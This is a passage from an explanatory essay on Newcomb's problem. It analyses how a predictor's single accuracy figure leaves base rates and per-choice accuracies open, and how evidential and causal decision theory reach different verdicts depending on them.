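# Imperfect Predictors in Newcomb's Problem: What an Accuracy Figure Leaves Open and How to Complete It

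## Newcomb's problem and what an accuracy figure could measure

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both, and you keep whatever is inside. Before you choose, a predictor has forecast what you will do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that you would take both. You know all of this except the forecast, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box.

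A one-boxer is someone who takes only the opaque box, and a two-boxer is someone who takes both. The payoffs are these:

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **You take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The puzzle needs a predictor with some skill, which writers usually describe with a single number, such as "90% accurate". That number could measure several different things, and the case for taking one box depends on which one it measures.

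### How reliable Nozick's predictor was

Nozick gave no figure for his predictor's accuracy. He asked readers to imagine a being in whose predictions they have "enormous confidence", and wrote, "It is crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct". The only figure he mentioned was for a less accurate predictor. He presumed that everybody would take both boxes "if the probability of the beings predicting correctly were only .6".

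The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes both remarks and thinks that Nozick was wrong about the .6, because many people would still take one box. Neither man had survey data, and the closest thing to evidence is a set of readers' letters about the puzzle. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*, printed Nozick's report on them. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both; the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Many of the one-boxers had calculated a cut-off and said they would take one box as long as the probability of a correct forecast was at least .5005. People who write to a mathematics column are not a random sample, but those who gave this cut-off would take one box at .6, and Nozick had presumed that no such people existed.

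Many later writers chose 90% as a figure to calculate with. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright say they turned Nozick's "enormous confidence" into a number for this purpose. They introduce it as a track record of being correct 90 percent of the time. In the calculation, however, they use 0.9 as both the probability of a one-box forecast given that you take one box and the probability of a two-box forecast given that you take both. Deriving these two conditional probabilities from a track record over everybody requires an extra assumption. How much that assumption matters depends on how the rival theories use the probabilities.

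### Two ways to rank the acts

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by their expected payoff given that you perform them. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If you take one box, a good predictor has probably foreseen it, so the million is probably there. If you take both, the predictor has probably foreseen that, so you will probably get $1,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box.

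Causal decision theory ranks acts by the payoff they can be expected to cause. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states how this differs from evidential decision theory in the notation statisticians use for cause and effect. An evidential agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the mean payoff among people who in fact perform a. A causal agent picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the mean payoff if an outside intervention made everyone perform the act without changing anything that isn't causally downstream of it. The forecast comes before the choice and isn't downstream of it, so forcing everyone to take one box would not change what the boxes contain.

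The dominance argument for two boxes gets to the same place without any probabilities. Suppose the opaque box is full: taking both gets you $1,001,000 and taking one gets you $1,000,000. Suppose it is empty: taking both gets you $1,000 and taking one gets you nothing. Either way the second box is worth an extra $1,000. An act that does better than its rival in every possible state of the world dominates it, and two-boxing dominates one-boxing here. The causal calculation agrees. Let p be your probability that the box is full. Then

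causal value of one box = p × $1,000,000

causal value of both boxes = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The same p appears in both lines because your choice has no effect on the box. It therefore cancels, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the predictor's record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the clash as one between efficacy and auspiciousness. One-boxing is a good sign that the box is full, but it does nothing to fill it.

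One-boxers have a reply, which is that dominance depends on how you cut up the possibilities. Schmidtz and Wright, following Nozick, set out a second table with the same acts and the same payoffs but different columns:

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **You take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither row is better in both columns, and if the first column is very likely, taking one box looks like the obvious choice. Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* concluded that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Whether the million is in the box is not probabilistically independent of the choice.

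Nozick had formulated this rule in 1969 and then rejected it because of cases like the following. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also inclines them to scholarship; the other did not. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Choosing the academic career would be evidence that he has the gene, so the readers' rule tells him to set dominance aside, and the evidential calculation then favors baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's paternity was settled long ago. He concluded that what matters is whether the act influences the state. He also cautioned, as his allies sometimes forget, that a clear case cannot by itself decide an unclear one, because whatever makes the second case harder might also be a reason to decide it differently.

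### The probabilities behind the figure

The second table also contains an easily missed assumption about accuracy. Its columns have fixed probabilities only if the predictor is equally likely to be right whichever choice you make. Nozick flagged this assumption in 1974 with a parenthetical "let us assume". Writing out the probabilities in full shows how much depends on it.

Take everyone who faces the predictor and sort them by what they did and what the predictor forecast. Three numbers describe the result:

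- The **base rate**, q, is the share of one-boxers among these people.
- The **accuracy for one-boxers**, r1, is the probability of a correct forecast given that the person takes one box.
- The **accuracy for two-boxers**, r2, is the probability of a correct forecast given that the person takes both.

| | Forecast: one box (full) | Forecast: two boxes (empty) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | q·r1 | q·(1 − r1) | q |
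| **Takes both boxes** | (1 − q)·(1 − r2) | (1 − q)·r2 | 1 − q |

The forecast is correct in the top left cell and in the bottom right cell. Add them and you get the **overall accuracy**, a, the share of all forecasts that are correct:

a = q·r1 + (1 − q)·r2

One more quantity matters. A one-boxer finds a full box with probability r1, and a two-boxer finds one with probability 1 − r2, since the predictor fills a two-boxer's box only by mistake. The difference between the two is the **discrimination**, J:

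J = r1 − (1 − r2) = r1 + r2 − 1

J is how much likelier a full box is for one-boxers than for two-boxers. It is zero when forecast and choice are independent.

Suppose 1,000 people face the predictor, and 800 of them one-box. It correctly forecasts 760 of the one-boxers (r1 = 0.95) and 140 of the 200 two-boxers (r2 = 0.7). It is therefore right about 900 of the 1,000 people, which makes it 90% accurate (a = 0.9). A million is found by 95% of the one-boxers and 30% of the two-boxers, so J = 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65.

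Somebody who hears only "90% accurate" cannot recover any of this. The figure supplies one equation, and the equation has three unknowns. All of the following predictors have the same overall accuracy:

| q | r1 | r2 | a | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The last predictor in the table does no better than a coin toss on one-boxers but is always right about two-boxers, who make up most of the people it predicts. Predictors can differ even more than those in the table, and one could simply make the same forecast about everyone. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore argued in 1975 that an accuracy figure alone does not determine the solution.

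So an accuracy figure needs a completion, a further stipulation that makes the problem fully specified. The usual one sets r1 and r2 equal to a common value r. Then a = q·r + (1 − q)·r = r, so the overall accuracy equals the accuracy for each choice, whatever the base rate. Neal includes this condition in his statement of the problem, while granting that the two accuracies could differ somewhat and that he equates them for simplicity. A stipulation about the population can determine J from a without determining r1 and r2. If one-boxers and two-boxers are equally common (q = 0.5), then a is the average of r1 and r2, so J = 2a − 1. An overall accuracy of 0.9 then gives J = 0.8 however the errors divide between the two groups.

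Both accuracies also require that some people take one box and others take both. If everyone took one box, there would be no predictions about two-boxers from which to calculate r2. Neal excludes such populations from the start.

### When the evidence favours one box

With these symbols the evidential calculation takes a few lines. A one-boxer gets the million with probability r1. A two-boxer gets $1,000 for certain, and the million on top of it with probability 1 − r2. So

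evidential value of one box = r1 × $1,000,000

evidential value of both boxes = $1,000 + (1 − r2) × $1,000,000

Subtract the second from the first:

difference = (r1 + r2 − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = J × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This is positive exactly when J is greater than 0.001, which is the whole evidential rule and does not involve the overall accuracy a. When r1 and r2 both equal r, J is 2r − 1 and the condition becomes r > 0.5005, the cut-off that the letter-writers of 1974 found.

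For the standard case, let r1 = r2 = 0.9. One-boxing has an evidential value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing has one of $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $101,000. The difference is $799,000, as the formula gives with J = 0.8. At Nozick's .6 the values are $600,000 and $401,000, so an evidential decision theorist still takes one box, by a margin of $199,000.

One-boxing can have the higher evidential expected value even if one of the two accuracies is below 0.5005, because the comparison depends on their sum. Suppose r1 = 0.6 and r2 = 0.45, so that the predictor is wrong about most two-boxers. Then J is 0.05, and one-boxing is worth $600,000, which is $49,000 more than the $551,000 from two-boxing.

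David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, stated the rule in this general form in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He averages your degree of belief that the predictive process will be right given that you take the thousand and your degree of belief that it will be right given that you decline it. He shows that the two theories disagree if and only if this average exceeds (1 + k)/2, where k (Lewis's r) is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With k = 0.001, the average has to exceed 0.5005, or equivalently, J has to exceed 0.001. Lewis's average is easy to confuse with overall accuracy, a, which weights the two choices by the base rate. His average weights them equally, however few people make one of them.

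The threshold depends on the stakes. Neal notes that some authors shrink the ratio between the prizes from 1,000 to as little as 10. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is 0.55 if the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. If each extra dollar matters less to you the more you have, the thousand is worth somewhat more than a thousandth of the million, so the threshold rises a little, but it stays low on any ordinary assumption. This is why Lewis thought the problem doesn't need a highly reliable predictor. The predictor could be a poor replica of you, or another prisoner in the same situation whose choice matches yours slightly more often than chance. Lewis himself would take the thousand at any level of reliability.

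Nozick and Lewis can both be right about reliability, because Nozick was guessing when people feel torn, while Lewis was working out when the theories conflict. A J barely above zero is enough for the theories to conflict.

All these calculations assume that you can take the frequencies in a predictor's track record as your own degrees of belief. An evidential calculation uses your own probabilities, given everything you know, whereas a track record is a fact about other people. You make this assumption when you put 0.9 into the formula because the predictor has been right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers.

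### Two senses of "determinate"

Complaints that Newcomb's problem is underspecified, or that some completion finally makes it determinate, run together two different ideas.

In one sense a problem is determinate when its description fixes the probabilities. Stipulate q = 0.5 and r1 = r2 = 0.9, and every cell of the probability table has a value: 0.45 and 0.05 in the top row, 0.05 and 0.45 in the bottom row. There is nothing further to ask about how forecasts and choices go together in this population. (There may be more to ask about how the predictor works, which matters for functional decision theory, the view that you should choose as if settling the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.)

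A problem can also be called determinate in another sense, when all the theories give the same verdict, and the stipulation just made does not make Newcomb's problem determinate in that sense. With every cell filled in, an evidential decision theorist prefers one box by $799,000 and a causal decision theorist prefers two by $1,000. They agree about every probability in the table but disagree about whether to evaluate an act by what it indicates or by what it causes, and no detail about the predictor's hit rate is relevant to that disagreement.

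The theories can also agree when the probabilities are unspecified. In a footnote, Lewis considers a predictive process that falls short of his low standard, perhaps because the replica is too unlike you or because both of you tend to choose at random. He concludes that the theories then don't clash and everyone should take the thousand. To reach that verdict, you need to know only that J is at most 0.001. For example, a predictor with r1 = 0.7 and r2 = 0.3 fills most of the boxes, while one with r1 = 0.2 and r2 = 0.8 leaves most of them empty. J is zero for both predictors, so evidential and causal decision theorists take both boxes in either case.

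## The view that one accuracy figure leaves the problem open

A constant predictor makes the same prediction about everyone, without examining anyone. If it always predicts "two boxes" and 10% of the people who face it take one box, it is correct with probability 0.9. This example is the simplest reason to think that "correct with probability 0.9" does not specify a problem.

Its accuracy is r1 = 0 for one-boxers and r2 = 1 for two-boxers, so its discrimination is J = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Every opaque box is empty, and one-boxers get nothing while two-boxers get $1,000. Because taking one box is no evidence that the million is there, evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Causal decision theory always recommends that, so the conflict that made the problem interesting disappears.

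A second constant predictor is also 90% accurate, but it fills every opaque box instead of none. Suppose 90% of people take one box and the predictor always forecasts "one box". One-boxers then get $1,000,000, two-boxers get $1,001,000, and J is again zero. Someone who knows only that a predictor is 90% accurate can't rule out either of these predictors.

If nearly everybody takes both boxes, a predictor can have an excellent record without any insight into individual players. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who contributed a chapter on game theory to Ahmed's 2018 collection *Newcomb's Problem*, recalled that this was how he first explained the predictor's success. The explanation comes easily to anyone who thinks two-boxing is obviously right.

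The constant predictor also undermines a popular argument for one-boxing. One-boxers point out that they almost always leave with $1,000,000 while two-boxers almost always leave with $1,000, and they ask, "Why ain'cha rich?" The usual answer, which Spencer describes in a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, is to compare only people who had the same opportunities. By that comparison two-boxers finish $1,000 ahead, as the dominance argument implies. But even the premise that one-boxers end up richer requires more than high overall accuracy. The average one-boxer's winnings exceed the average two-boxer's by J × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is also the evidential margin. With a constant predictor J is 0, so two-boxers are $1,000 richer on average.

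### Adding the base rate

Adding the base rate, q, doesn't fully supply what is missing, because predictors with the same overall accuracy and base rate can differ in where their errors fall. Suppose the overall accuracy is 0.9 and the base rate is 0.1. Of 1,000 people, 100 take one box and 900 take both, and each predictor below is right about exactly 900 of the 1,000.

| One-boxers forecast correctly | Two-boxers forecast correctly | r1 | r2 | J | Evidential margin for one box |
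|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| 50 of 100 | 850 of 900 | 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.444 | $443,444 |
| 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $799,000 |

The middle predictor does no better on one-boxers than a coin toss. Even so, a one-boxer is nine times as likely as a two-boxer to find a full box (50% against 5.6%), so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. Most readers who hear "90% accurate" think of the predictor in the last row. It makes 90 mistakes about two-boxers, where the constant predictor makes none, but it makes up for them by correctly predicting most of the one-boxers.

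Knowing both a and q still leaves one equation, 0.1 × r1 + 0.9 × r2 = 0.9, with two unknowns. The solutions range from the constant predictor to r1 = 1 and r2 = 0.889, so J can be anything from 0 to 0.889.

### When accuracy does show skill

That range starts at zero only because the accuracy in the example equals that of the best constant predictor. A more accurate predictor in the same population must have some discrimination, and a short proof shows how much.

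Let m be the share of people who make the commoner choice, so that m is the larger of q and 1 − q. The best constant predictor forecasts that choice for everyone and has accuracy m. As long as some people make each choice, the following holds for any predictor:

J ≥ (a − m) / (1 − m)

To see why, count errors instead of successes. Let e1 = 1 − r1 be the share of one-boxers the predictor gets wrong, and e2 = 1 − r2 the share of two-boxers it gets wrong. Then

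J = 1 − (e1 + e2)

1 − a = q·e1 + (1 − q)·e2

The rarer choice has share 1 − m, so both q and 1 − q are at least 1 − m. Replacing each of them by 1 − m can only make the right-hand side of the second line smaller:

1 − a ≥ (1 − m)·(e1 + e2)

Hence e1 + e2 is at most (1 − a)/(1 − m), and J is at least 1 − (1 − a)/(1 − m), which equals (a − m)/(1 − m). For a fixed number of mistakes, J is lowest when all of them are about the smaller group, because each mistake is a larger fraction of that group. When a is at least m, a predictor with this pattern of mistakes meets the bound exactly.

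Take a = 0.95 and q = 0.1. The lower bound on J is (0.95 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. In a group of 1,000, the predictor makes 50 mistakes. At worst, all 50 are about the 100 one-boxers, which leaves r1 = 0.5 and r2 = 1. An evidential decision theorist still takes one box, because its expected payoff is higher by at least $499,000. An accuracy five percentage points above the constant predictor's is enough to settle the evidential verdict here, although J could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.944.

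Far less than five points would be enough. The evidential threshold is J > 0.001, and the bound guarantees this once a exceeds m + 0.001 × (1 − m), which is 0.9001 with 10% one-boxers. A predictor who is right 90.02% of the time is therefore good enough to make the two theories disagree, while one who is right 90% of the time may be a constant predictor.

So the objection is much weaker against someone who knows the base rate. It is just as strong against someone who doesn't, because for every accuracy below 1, a constant predictor achieves it in some population. If one person in a thousand takes one box, a predictor that always predicts two boxes is right 99.9% of the time. So if Nozick's requirement that the predictor be "almost certain to be correct" is about overall accuracy, it does not exclude a constant predictor. Perfect accuracy does exclude one when some people make each choice,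 because if a = 1, then r1 and r2 both have to be 1.

Whether a predictor is infallible or only extremely accurate makes a large difference to the decision for someone who knows only its overall accuracy. An accuracy of 1 determines J, but an accuracy of 0.999 is compatible with any J from zero upwards, and with values slightly below zero if the population is lopsided enough. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* notes that many solutions focus on the infallible predictor, partly because the difference can seem not to matter to the decision.

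A perfect record must also include both one-boxers and two-boxers to show that the predictor can tell them apart. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a superintelligence called Omega has predicted correctly on all 100 observed occasions. If all 100 people had taken both boxes, a predictor that always predicted two-boxing would have done as well. Yudkowsky rules this out by reporting separately what the two-boxers and the one-boxers found.

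Accuracy above m shows that a predictor has skill, but a skilled predictor can also score below m. With q = 0.1 and r1 = r2 = 0.8, the overall accuracy is 0.8, which is lower than the 0.9 achieved by predicting "two boxes" for everyone. J is still 0.6, and one-boxing has the higher evidential value by $599,000, so it would be a mistake to dismiss this predictor because a constant forecast is more accurate.

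### What constant predictors would score in the polls

The share of people who take one box determines how much of a predictor's record a constant forecast could explain. Polls give some idea of that share, but with no money at stake they are a weak guide to what people would do in front of the boxes.

Two surveys of professional philosophers included Newcomb's problem. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the online forum Less Wrong, reports that in the earlier PhilPapers survey 292 of 931 respondents accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 198 accepted or leaned toward one, and 441 gave some other answer. Among the 31 specialists in decision theory, 19 favoured two boxes and 8 favoured one. In the 2020 survey, according to Wikipedia, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one. A commenter on the Less Wrong post said that the forum's readers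 favoured one box by about nine to one.

The table below leaves out everyone who took neither side and adds the readers' letters that Nozick sorted for *Scientific American*. Its last column applies the bound to a predictor who correctly predicts 90% of each group.

| Group | One box : two boxes | Best constant forecast | Its accuracy (m) | Least J if a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to *Scientific American* | 89 : 37 | "one box" | 71% | 0.66 |
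| Philosophers, earlier survey | 198 : 292 | "two boxes" | 60% | 0.75 |
| Decision theorists, earlier survey | 8 : 19 | "two boxes" | 70% | 0.66 |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 31.2 : 39.0 | "two boxes" | 56% | 0.78 |
| Less Wrong readers (a commenter's estimate) | 9 : 1 | "one box" | 90% | 0 |

A predictor who was right about 90% of philosophers would have to be telling one-boxers from two-boxers, because making the same forecast for everyone would be much less accurate. The evidential case for taking one box would then be secure. The same is true for the people Nozick first asked, who he said divided almost evenly. At q = 0.5, a constant predictor is right half the time, and an accuracy of 0.9 requires J to be 0.8. Less Wrong is the exception. If the commenter's ratio is right, a predictor there could be 90% accurate by filling every box without looking at anybody.

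Every constant predictor in the table also passes a test that people often quote for Newcomb's problem. *against newcomb* (2025), a blog post, reports general agreement that the predictor's exact accuracy does not matter so long as it is slightly better than chance, and cites the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez for the figure "> 0.5005, to be precise". That cut-off is correct when the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. It is far too weak as a condition on overall accuracy, because a predictor that predicts "two boxes" for every philosopher meets it and still has a J of zero.

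### Levi's objection and the replies to it

Isaac Levi introduced this objection in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975) and returned to the problem in *A Note on Newcombmania* (1982). As Neal reconstructs the argument, Levi takes "highly accurate" to mean that the overall probability of a correct forecast is close to 1. If one choice is much more common than the other, this probability can be close to 1 even though the predictor is often wrong about people who make the rarer choice. Applying evidential decision theory requires the accuracy for each choice, so Levi concludes that the solution is indeterminate.

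Levi finds the probabilities indeterminate, so his objection applies to people who use an accuracy figure to calculate an evidential case for taking one box, and to anyone who assumes that such a figure is enough to make the two theories conflict.

Neal does not dispute the logic, but replies that it is natural to read "accurate" as a claim about each choice separately, because that reading concerns the predictor's skill and does not depend on how many people choose each way. Some authors add a clause to specify this reading. Gallow, in his review of *Newcomb's Problem*, describes a predictor who is right about 60% of the time and adds that "her reliability is independent of whether they paid or not" (in his version, paying £1,000 replaces taking one box).

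One can also try to answer the objection by excluding the constant predictor by definition. Bermúdez, as Gallow reports, counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if evidential and causal decision theory disagree about it, which they never do when the predictor is constant. This definition doesn't help someone who faces the boxes and has heard only that the predictor is "90% accurate". She can't tell whether her situation meets the definition, and if she is an evidential decision theorist, she doesn't know what to do. Gallow finds it hard to disagree with James Joyce, another contributor to the collection, who complains that authors have been unclear about which decision they are discussing.

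Levi later defended a thesis that makes the gap harder to close from the inside. Suppose "correct with probability 0.9" is meant as your own probability that the predictor is right about you. By the ordinary rules, that probability is an average:

P(correct) = P(you take one box) × r1 + P(you take both) × r2

The weights are now your own probabilities for what you are about to do. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi argues that you should have no such probabilities while you are deliberating, because you can't treat an option as open and also forecast whether you will take it. If he is right, the average has no weights, and 0.9 can be your probability of a correct forecast only if r1 and r2 are both 0.9. If they have any other values, you would have to be told each one separately.

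Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, rejects the thesis and says that Levi's arguments for it rest on a flawed model of how to measure belief. The dispute has limited bearing on Newcomb's problem. The evidential rule uses r1 and r2 but not the probability of the agent's own choice, so an agent on either side can apply it once she knows both numbers. The two sides would disagree only about whether an overall accuracy figure could ever help her find them.

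### The probability of the choice given the forecast

The accuracies r1 and r2 are probabilities of the forecast given the choice, so stating two numbers does not help if they are probabilities of the choice given the forecast. The two kinds are easy to confuse. Someone who audits the predictor's past forecasts might report that 90% of the people predicted to take one box did so, and that 90% of the people predicted to take both did so. That report does not mean that r1 = r2 = 0.9. Similarly, the share of sick people who test positive on a medical test can be very different from the share of positive tests that belong to sick people.

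If a million people face the predictor, it forecasts one-boxing for only 100 of them, and both of the auditor's figures are 0.9, then evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes.

| | Forecast: one box (full) | Forecast: two boxes (empty) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | 90 | 99,990 | 100,080 |
| **Takes both boxes** | 10 | 899,910 | 899,920 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

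Read down the columns and the predictor looks excellent. Of the 100 people with a full box, 90 took one box, and of the 999,900 with an empty box, 899,910 took both. Its overall accuracy is exactly 0.9. But a chooser needs the rows, because what she can condition on is her choice. Of the 100,080 people who took one box, 90 found a million, which makes r1 about 0.0009. Of the 899,920 who took both, 10 found one. So

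evidential value of one box = (90 / 100,080) × $1,000,000 ≈ $899

evidential value of both boxes = $1,000 + (10 / 899,920) × $1,000,000 ≈ $1,011

Two-boxing wins by about $112. The predictor is a constant predictor in all but 100 cases, and those 100 are too few to give the average one-boxer much chance of getting the million.

To find where the verdict changes, let f be the share of people for whom the predictor forecasts one box, and keep both of the auditor's figures at 0.9. The base rate is then q = 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.8f, and a few lines of algebra give

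J = 0.8 × f(1 − f) / (q(1 − q))

For small f this is roughly 8.9 × f. J reaches the threshold of 0.001 when f is about 0.00011, so evidential decision theory takes both boxes if the predictor forecasts one-boxing less than about 0.011% of the time. (It does so again at the other extreme, when the predictor forecasts two-boxing that rarely.)

This case is deliberately extreme. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for just 1% of people, J is about 0.08 and one-boxing leads by about $81,000. But if the larger prize is only 10 times the smaller, J has to exceed 0.1, and the same two figures of 0.9 favour two-boxing whenever the predictor forecasts one-boxing less than about 1.2% of the time. It is not hard to imagine a predictor that seldom forecasts that anyone will leave $1,000 behind, so at those stakes the order of the conditional probability matters in practice.

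### Two games in one story

Besides omitting the numbers discussed so far, the story fails to settle which game you are playing, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Benford, a physicist who had worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

They start from the two ways of writing the joint probability of a choice and a forecast:

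P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice, forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

The lines are arithmetically equivalent, but Wolpert and Benford turn them into different games by specifying who controls which factor. A reasoner they call Fearful uses the first line, in which the predictor fixes P(forecast | choice), its accuracy, and you fix P(choice). If the predictor is perfect, your best move is to take one box with probability 1, and you collect $1,000,000.

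Their other reasoner, Realist, uses the second line. The predictor fixes P(forecast), and you fix P(choice | forecast). You don't know the forecast, so you have to choose with the same probabilities whatever it was. You then do best by taking both boxes, which brings you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the forecast.

The two games are incompatible except in trivial cases. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α about either choice, with α above one half, and suppose you sometimes take one box and sometimes both. A full box then has probability α when you take one box and 1 − α when you take both. The forecast is therefore correlated with your choice, but Realist's game requires them to be independent. Both descriptions can hold only if you always make the same choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that dominance and expected utility never really conflict in Newcomb's problem.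 Fearful and Realist each maximise expected utility, but in different games, and the story does not specify which game is being played.

The constant predictor is also the most accurate one possible in Realist's game, where forecast and choice are independent. Suppose a quarter of people take one box and the predictor forecasts one box with probability p, whatever they do. Its overall accuracy is 0.25p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 − 0.5p, which is highest at p = 0. In general, the best such a predictor can do is name the more common choice every time, so its accuracy can't exceed m, the share of people who make that choice. With 10% one-boxers, a predictor can be 90% accurate overall in either game, but it can be 90% accurate for each choice only in Fearful's. A reader who takes the figure to apply to each choice separately has therefore already ruled out Realist's game.

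Wolpert and Benford also call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant, and perfect prediction "a red herring". They are right that the incompatibility doesn't depend on accuracy, since it arises for every α above one half, but what Fearful should do does depend on it. At α = 0.5004, the discrimination is 0.0008, and Fearful should take both boxes because the expected payoff is $200 higher. They also discuss a variant in which you first pick the game and then play it against a predictor who would be perfect in Fearful's. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing more than 99.9% of the time, you should pick Realist's game and take both boxes. Otherwise, you should pick Fearful's game and take one box. The answer therefore depends on how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing, which an accuracy figure alone doesn't give you.

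Neal objects that the second game removes the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill, because a predictor has none if its forecast is independent of the choice. He adds that a two-boxer does not need that game, because a forecast can depend on your choice probabilistically without depending on it causally, and causal decision theory was designed for this combination. He quotes Lewis's insistence that an agent should weigh the possible states by their unconditional probabilities, not by their probabilities given the act.

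A causal decision theorist can therefore accept all of Fearful's probabilities and still reach Realist's answer.

Wolpert and Benford could reply that Fearful's game involves more than a table of probabilities, because you set P(choice) while P(forecast | choice) stays fixed, and so you affect the forecast. They come close to saying this in a footnote, where they write that, in the language of causal networks, Fearful's choice "causally influences" the forecast, as it would in a game where you move first. They grant that such a game contradicts the stipulation that the predictor moves first. On that causal reading, a causal decision theorist would also take one box, but the problem would no longer be Nozick's. It remains his if the game keeps only the probabilities, and then the two theories still disagree about it.

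Gallow makes a related point against Reuben Stern, who argues in Ahmed's collection that the dispute is about whether your choice is the kind of event a predictor could foresee. Gallow replies that an evidential decision theorist will take one box if her choice is predictable and both if it isn't, while a causal decision theorist will take both either way. Replacing correlated forecasts with independent ones likewise changes only what the evidential theorist does, so the two sides can't have been disagreeing about whether the forecasts are correlated.

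Wolpert and Benford also say that their paradox and its resolution stay the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice. Few causal decision theorists would accept that. If the predictor filled the box after seeing your choice, taking one box would cause the million to be there, so causal decision theorists would take one box.

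## The view that accuracy should be stated for each choice

Most careful authors fill this gap by stating r1 and r2 instead of a single overall figure. These two numbers determine J and therefore the evidential verdict, and the causal verdict doesn't depend on them. The base rate and the share of boxes that are full remain unknown. If r1 = r2 = 0.9, that share could be anywhere from just above 10% (if almost everyone takes both boxes) to just below 90% (if almost everyone takes one), but neither theory's verdict depends on it.

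The accuracy figures for the two choices are usually equal. Gallow uses 60% for both. In his version, an evil genius has already given you a sealed cheque, for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would now pay her £1,000 and for £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. You are 60% confident that she foresaw your payment if you pay, and 60% confident that she foresaw your refusal if you refuse. This confidence is based on thousands of earlier games, in which she was right about 60% of those who paid and 60% of those who refused. Paying then has an evidential value of £599,400, and refusing has one of £400,600. If you knew only that she was right 60% of the time overall, you couldn't rule out that 60% of the earlier players refused and that she predicted refusal every time. In that case every cheque would be for £1,000, and you would have no reason to pay her on either evidential or causal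 decision theory.

Neal's condition (i) for a Newcomb problem requires the probability of a correct prediction to be "the same for Participants who take one box and those who take two". He defines this probability from the standpoint of an outside observer who has counted past predictions. A separate condition covers whether a player who knows more about herself should adopt it.

No real predictor would meet condition (i) exactly, so Neal also allows each accuracy to differ from the common value r by up to a small amount ε. That puts J within 2ε of 2r − 1. With r = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.02, J lies between 0.76 and 0.84, and the evidential verdict is the same throughout that range. If r is 0.51 with the same tolerance, J could be anything from −0.02 to 0.06, so the verdict could be to take one box or both.

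According to Neal, James Joyce's looser conditions, in his chapter of Ahmed's collection, allow the two accuracies to differ. The first condition, which Gallow quotes, links each act to a type of brain state: you are certain that you will perform the act if and only if you were in that state earlier. The second is that the prediction correlates with the brain state. Such a predictor works like a diagnostic test, which can be better at recognising one state than another. Medical statisticians therefore report two rates for a test, its sensitivity and its specificity, and r1 and r2 are the same two rates for a predictor.

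Equal accuracies can also depend on an easily overlooked assumption. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) writes an "imperfect Newcomb" problem as a short program, with $10 in place of the million and $1 in place of the thousand. The program draws a prediction and a choice independently, each by a fair coin toss. It then multiplies the weight of each matching pair by 4/5 and each mismatched pair by 1/5, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This gives a predictor with r1 = r2 = 0.8. One-boxers average $8 and two-boxers average $3, so one-boxing leads by $5, down from $9 with a perfect predictor.

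The accuracies come out equal here only because the coin for the prediction was fair. Suppose the program initially drew "one box" as the prediction only 10% of the time and kept the weights of 4/5 and 1/5. Then

r1 = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

r2 = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97

The 80% still appears in the program, but it is no longer the accuracy for either choice. (The coin for the choice can be as biased as you like without affecting r1 or r2.)

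### Why equality seems natural

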